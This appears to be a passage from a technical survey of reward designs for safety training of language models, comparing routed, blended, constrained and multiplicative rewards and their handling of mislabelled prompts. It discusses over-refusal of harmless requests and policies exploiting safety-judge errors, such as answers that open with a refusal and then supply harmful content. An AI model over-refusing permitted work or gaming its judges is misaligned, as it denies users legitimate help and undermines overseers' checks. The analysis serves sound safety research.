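$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}}, & c > 0.7 \\ r_{\text{safety}} \times r_{\text{help}}, & 0.3 \le c \le 0.7 \\ r_{\text{help}}, & c < 0.3 \end{cases}$$

Both test prompts fall in the middle range, where a refusal scores 0.2. The explanation about sleeping pills scores 0.56 and the email instructions score 0.1, so the better answer scores higher in each case: explaining for the first prompt and refusing for the second.

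This route doesn't catch prompts that the classifier mislabels with confidence. If a good disguise lowers the email request's score to 0.05, the request still goes to the helpfulness reward. Widening the middle range catches more of these prompts but soon takes in most of the pool. *Jev-as-a-Reward* reports a comparable trade-off for answers. Its system sent an answer to a second judge whenever Jev's confidence was below 0.93. That covered 19.4% of answers, but Jev still confidently passed 11.2% of the harmful ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 reduced that share to 1.9% but sent 63% of all answers to the second judge.

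### Weighting the rewards by probability

A pipeline can also use the probability directly and blend the two rewards for every prompt:

$$R = c\, r_{\text{safety}} + (1-c)\, r_{\text{help}}$$

If c is calibrated, the blended reward is the average reward the answer would get if the true label were drawn at random with those odds. For the pill question at c = 0.6, a refusal gets 0.68 and the explanation gets 0.74, so the blend corrects the error. For the email request at c = 0.4, a refusal gets 0.52 and the instructions get 0.64, so the blend still rewards the wrong answer more.

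Answering gets a higher reward than refusing when c is below g/(g + l), where g is the helpfulness gained by answering and l is the safety score lost. This is the break-even formula for a cluster of prompts, applied to a single prompt. The break-even probability is 67% for the pill question and 47% for the email request. At c = 0.5, the blend would correctly favor answering the pill question and refusing the email request, which no hard label could do without knowing which prompt was which. Doubling the weight on safety would correctly make refusal win on the email request at c = 0.4, but it would also make refusal win again on the pill question at c = 0.6. The weight therefore works much like a threshold.

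GRPO removes most of the smoothing that comes from blending the rewards, because it divides by the standard deviation. In the pill question, with two refusals and six explanations, the explanations lead by only 0.06, yet the refusals get an advantage of −1.73 and the explanations +0.58, exactly what a correct label would have given. If c were 0.7, the refusals would lead by 0.03 and get +1.73. The blend therefore acts like a hard label again, except that the value of c at which the preference flips depends on the answers' scores. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its update would stay small when the classifier is unsure. These results follow from the formulas and still need to be tested by experiment.

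### A safety check that ignores the label

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early reward of this kind. Meta tagged prompts that might draw unsafe responses and trained two reward models, one for safety (R_s) and one for helpfulness (R_h). They combined the scores as follows, for a prompt x and an answer y:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y), & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y), & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

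With the tag alone, this would be an ordinary routed reward. Under the second condition, an answer that the safety model rates below 0.15 gets that low score whatever the prompt's label. The instructions for breaking into the email account would therefore get 0.1 instead of 1.0. A refusal passes the safety check and gets its helpfulness score of 0.2, which is higher than the instructions' 0.1.

The backstop doesn't help with the pill question, because the question's tag already sends every answer to the safety model, and no matching rule sends plainly safe and useful answers back to the helpfulness model. The design therefore catches false negatives but not false positives.

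How many false negatives the 0.15 cut-off catches depends on the safety model. On Meta's safety test set, the cut-off had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 45% of the unsafe answers got through. Suppose a GRPO group contained eight unsafe sets of email instructions. (*Llama 2* used PPO, so this is only an illustration.) About four would get the low safety score, and four would keep a helpfulness score of 1.0. Those last four would have positive advantages, so the policy would learn to write harmful answers in whatever style the safety model fails to recognise.

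The precision figure implies that 11% of the answers below the cut-off were safe. That share would be higher in ordinary traffic, where unsafe answers are rarer, just as a larger share of a prompt classifier's flags are false there. A backstop can therefore penalise good answers to correctly labelled prompts.

### Several judges as constraints

Meta researchers extended the idea in 2024 with constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO). It treats some requirements as constraints that an answer has to satisfy before its reward counts. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) sets out the formal version. Each constraint C_m defines a set Σ_m of prompt-answer pairs that satisfy it, and the feasible region is the set of pairs that satisfy all M of them:

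$$\Sigma = \Sigma_1 \cap \Sigma_2 \cap \dots \cap \Sigma_M$$

Training then increases the reward within that region, while a limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the policy close to a reference model. In one variant, the policy generates several answers to a prompt and is then trained on the best one with a supervised step.

CGPO's constraints come from what Meta called a mixture of judges, which combines fixed rules with language models. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that CGPO improved on standard training by 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2 and 12.5% on Arena-Hard, but needs more computing because it runs several reward models and judges. Both benchmarks test general ability, so these results don't show how CGPO handles mislabelled safety prompts.

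Suppose one constraint requires a safety score of at least 0.5 and the reward is the helpfulness score. The email instructions violate the constraint, so a refusal with a reward of 0.2 is the best answer left. The explanation about sleeping pills satisfies the constraint and has the highest reward, 0.8. Both test prompts get the right response as long as the same constraint and reward apply to every prompt. If the label decides which judges apply, the pill question might instead fall under a rule that requires a refusal, which would rule out the explanation.

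A mixture could also include a judge that rejects unnecessary refusals. That judge would catch false positives directly, but like the prompt classifier, it would have to decide whether the request was harmless. Seeing the answers as well might make that easier.

Pass-or-fail constraints also often give every answer in a group the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards when the judge's probability was rounded to 0 or 1, compared with 70–75% when the probability itself was the reward. Adding a graded helpfulness score would break many of these ties among the answers that pass.

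### Helpfulness times safety

OpenAI's safe-completions method, mentioned earlier for its handling of dual-use prompts, removes the choice between the two rewards. For each safety-related prompt, Yuan and colleagues use two reward models that read the prompt and the final answer. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully respects OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for borderline or minor ones. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked. It is also high if the answer helps indirectly, with a clear explanation of why the model won't go further and a constructive alternative. The reward is their product:

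$$r = h \cdot s$$

For the pill question, a short refusal scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the explanation scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. For the email request, a short refusal scores 0.2 and the instructions score 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The calculation doesn't use a harmful-or-harmless label, so the two wrong labels don't affect these scores.

In the email example, a short refusal outscores the instructions by only a small margin. If the safety model rated the instructions 0.25 instead of 0.1, they would win by 0.05, and GRPO would turn that lead into a strong push towards compliance. A refusal that suggested how to recover one's own account might earn a helpfulness score of 0.5 and win easily. The reward is therefore safer when the policy already writes informative refusals. OpenAI's supervised stage, which comes before reinforcement learning, teaches the model to write refusals that offer a reason and an alternative,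 as well as direct answers and high-level answers without operational detail.

### What the OpenAI comparison found

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, one to refuse or comply and the other to give safe completions. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. They also compared two released models, o3 (trained with refusals) and GPT-5 Thinking (trained with safe completions), but these differ in many other ways.

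On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, a grading model rated the controlled safe-completions version safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also rated slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point more helpful on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

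Human reviewers compared the same pairs of models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without knowing which model had written each answer and without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Measure | Controlled, refusals | Controlled, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model's answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
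| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

Safe completions also reduced the share of answers rated clearly unsafe by 33% in the controlled pair and 50% in the released pair. The remaining failures were milder. On 620 prompts about biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal model on malicious prompts about illicit activity, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to low-severity failures.

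This is good evidence that the whole method works better than refusal training. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding the effects of wrong labels, because Yuan and colleagues didn't count mislabelled training prompts or vary their number. Fixing false positives should mainly help on benign prompts, where helpfulness rose only slightly, although scores there may already have been near the top of the scale. The largest gain came on malicious prompts, where a correct label would still have required a refusal and the model learned from the new reward to refuse more usefully.

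### What labels still decide

Safe completions need labels for two decisions. The first is which prompts count as safety-related, because only those get the two-part reward. If the pipeline scores the email request as an ordinary writing task, the instructions presumably get the full helpfulness score of 1.0, and the false negative is as harmful as before.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the pipeline counts a harmless recipe request as safety-related, the answer would have a safety score near 1, so its reward would be almost the same as its helpfulness score. Sending 7,840 harmless prompts to the safety branch could teach the model a great deal of refusal if a refusal judge sets the reward. If the reward is the product of the safety and helpfulness scores, most of those prompts would keep the right ranking of answers, so a developer can set a much lower threshold and miss fewer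 harmful prompts. The main drawback is having to run the safety model on more answers.

The second decision is which policy applies. Each prompt in OpenAI's pipeline has a category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy, whose written policy defines what counts as a violation. If the scene in the novel is romantic and the pipeline files the email request under erotic content, the safety model may detect no violation of that policy. The instructions would then get 1 × 1 = 1. A judge that checked every answer against all the policies would avoid this error but use more compute.

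*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that. It scores answers to safety prompts on ten kinds of harm, using the policy model itself as the judge. An unsafe answer gets −1, a safe one +1.25, and one that is both safe and friendly +2.5. If a harmless prompt reached this branch by mistake, the scoring would work fairly well, because a helpful explanation could earn twice as much as a curt refusal. But a friendly refusal could earn as much as the explanation, so the reward would not favor answering.

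### Other ways to combine the scores

*SAVeR²* (2026) adds its scores instead of multiplying them, with separate terms for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness on top of a base safety reward. Equal weights gave the best safety results on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, but those results don't show how the weights affect harmless prompts.

Beacon, the method in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, keeps the label but adds a safety limit to the harmless branch. A reward model scores each answer for safety (r_s), utility (r_u) and honesty (r_o), and r̄ is the average of the three:

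$$R = \begin{cases} r_s, & \text{harmful prompt} \\ \min(r_s, \bar r), & \text{benign prompt} \end{cases}$$

An answer that breaks the required format gets zero on either branch. On the benign branch, high utility can't make up for an unsafe answer's low safety score, and a safe but useless refusal can't score above its average. The table applies a simple sum and Beacon's rule to the two test prompts, assuming an honesty score of 0.8 for every answer.

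| Reward | Pills: refusal | Pills: explanation | Email: refusal | Email: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed by the wrong label | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Helpfulness times safety | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Helpfulness plus safety, equal weights | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Beacon's rule with the wrong label | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.1 |

The sum gets both prompts right only while the weight on helpfulness stays below about 1.1 times the weight on safety. Above that, the email instructions score higher than the refusal. The product doesn't have this problem, because multiplying either score by a constant leaves its ranking unchanged.

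Beacon's rule fixes the email request by the widest margin but does not fix the pill question. Like *Llama 2*'s backstop, it catches only false negatives.

Another part of Beacon could make false positives worse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that about half of the groups in their GRPO runs on harmful prompts contained only unsafe answers, so they added a term that trains the model directly on a prewritten safe answer to each prompt labelled harmful. If the prompt is harmless and its safe answer is a refusal, the policy learns to refuse even if it has never sampled a refusal. This term would remove the protection that plain GRPO gives to a mislabelled prompt that the policy always answers.

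With correct labels, the separate reward for benign prompts reduces over-refusal. Qwen3-8B refused 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts after full training and 7.8% after the same training without that reward. Its average rate of safety errors was about the same, at 1.88% with the reward and 2.04% without it.

### Competing rewards

SEAR, the successor to TARS by Kim and Kumar, rewards harmful reasoning as well as a safe final answer. The hope is that thinking through both readings of an ambiguous prompt will lead the model to refuse only when it has to.

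The first version added the two scores into a single reward for the whole response. Harmful reasoning kept increasing during training, spread to harmless prompts and lowered the quality of the answers to them. The final version scores the reasoning and the answer separately. On a prompt labelled harmful, the words of the reasoning get the harm reward and the words of the answer get the safety reward, each with its own group average and standard deviation.

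Kim and Kumar measured how often models resisted two kinds of attack (D) and how often they answered harmless but alarming prompts (C), then combined the two rates as their quadratic mean, √((D² + C²)/2). SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for training on the answer's safety alone and 0.910 for the single combined reward. The score doesn't show how balanced the two rates are, since a model with 93% on both gets the same score as one with 100% and 85.4%. SEAR was also safer when an attacker wrote the first sentences of its reasoning. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers averaged 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model trained on answer safety alone.

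SEAR still uses the label to route every prompt, and a wrong label may do more harm in the final version than in the first. In the first version, the reward for harmful reasoning would usually outweigh the tiny safety gap between a refusal and a list of souvenirs. The final version divides the answers' scores by their own standard deviation, so if two refusals score slightly higher than six equally rated lists, the refusals get +1.73 and the lists −0.58. The cut-off used in TARS would probably prevent this. A harmful prompt labelled harmless gets only a helpfulness reward, with no safety check on the answer. SEAR therefore limits over-refusal by changing how the model reasons, and it does not correct the rewards for misrouted prompts. Kim and Kumar did not test whether that reasoning also protects against wrong labels.

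### When judges replace labels

Every remedy based on evaluating the answer depends on a judge, and judges make mistakes too. Unlike label errors, the policy can exploit these mistakes, because it generates the answers and can drift towards those the judge wrongly accepts.

Whether training reduces the share of harmful answers that the judge confidently passes depends on the reward. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*'s main Llama run, such answers fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful prompts when the reward was Jev's probability. With WildGuard as the judge, the share rose in both runs according to a second reference judge's labels, but the rise was statistically significant in only one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of these answers opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content. The main reference judge's labels showed no such rise, so the evidence is mixed.

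A stronger judge doesn't necessarily catch the harmful answers that a weaker one misses. Human annotators marked as harmful ten answers that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. The sample is small, and some of the ten may be doubtful cases because the annotators often disagreed.

Adding judges can also raise refusals. When *Jev-as-a-Reward* sent Jev's uncertain verdicts to GPT-4o mini, the Llama model's refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard prompts rose from 25.6% to 49.7% in one run and from 15.7% to 39.3% in the other, with no clear gain in safety. Among those uncertain cases, GPT-4o mini flagged 58.1% of the harmless answers and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25.8%, so a better second judge would probably do less damage.

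A safety score on every prompt carries the same risk, even when it is multiplied by helpfulness. If a refusal has a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score h_r, an answer with scores h_a and s_a earns more than the refusal only when:

$$s_a > \frac{h_r}{h_a}$$

For the pill question, the explanation outscores a short refusal if its safety score is above 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To outscore a refusal that offers general advice and a helpline, with a helpfulness score of 0.5, it needs a safety score above 0.625. If it scores 0.6, the policy learns to redirect a user who asked a harmless question. Rewarding informative refusals makes harmful prompts safer to train on, but it also makes unnecessary refusals more likely to outscore a full answer. A test that counts only outright refusals could miss these polite, partial answers.

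The conservative intent classifier described earlier played no part in OpenAI's reward, but it affects the results because it put some dual-use test prompts in the malicious group. If a quarter of the "malicious" prompts were really dual-use, and helpfulness rose by 2 points on those and 0.7 on the rest, the average gain would be just over 1 point, about what Yuan and colleagues report for the controlled pair. That average would overstate the gain on truly malicious prompts. The human reviewers' overall ratings don't depend on that sorting, so they are stronger evidence for the method.
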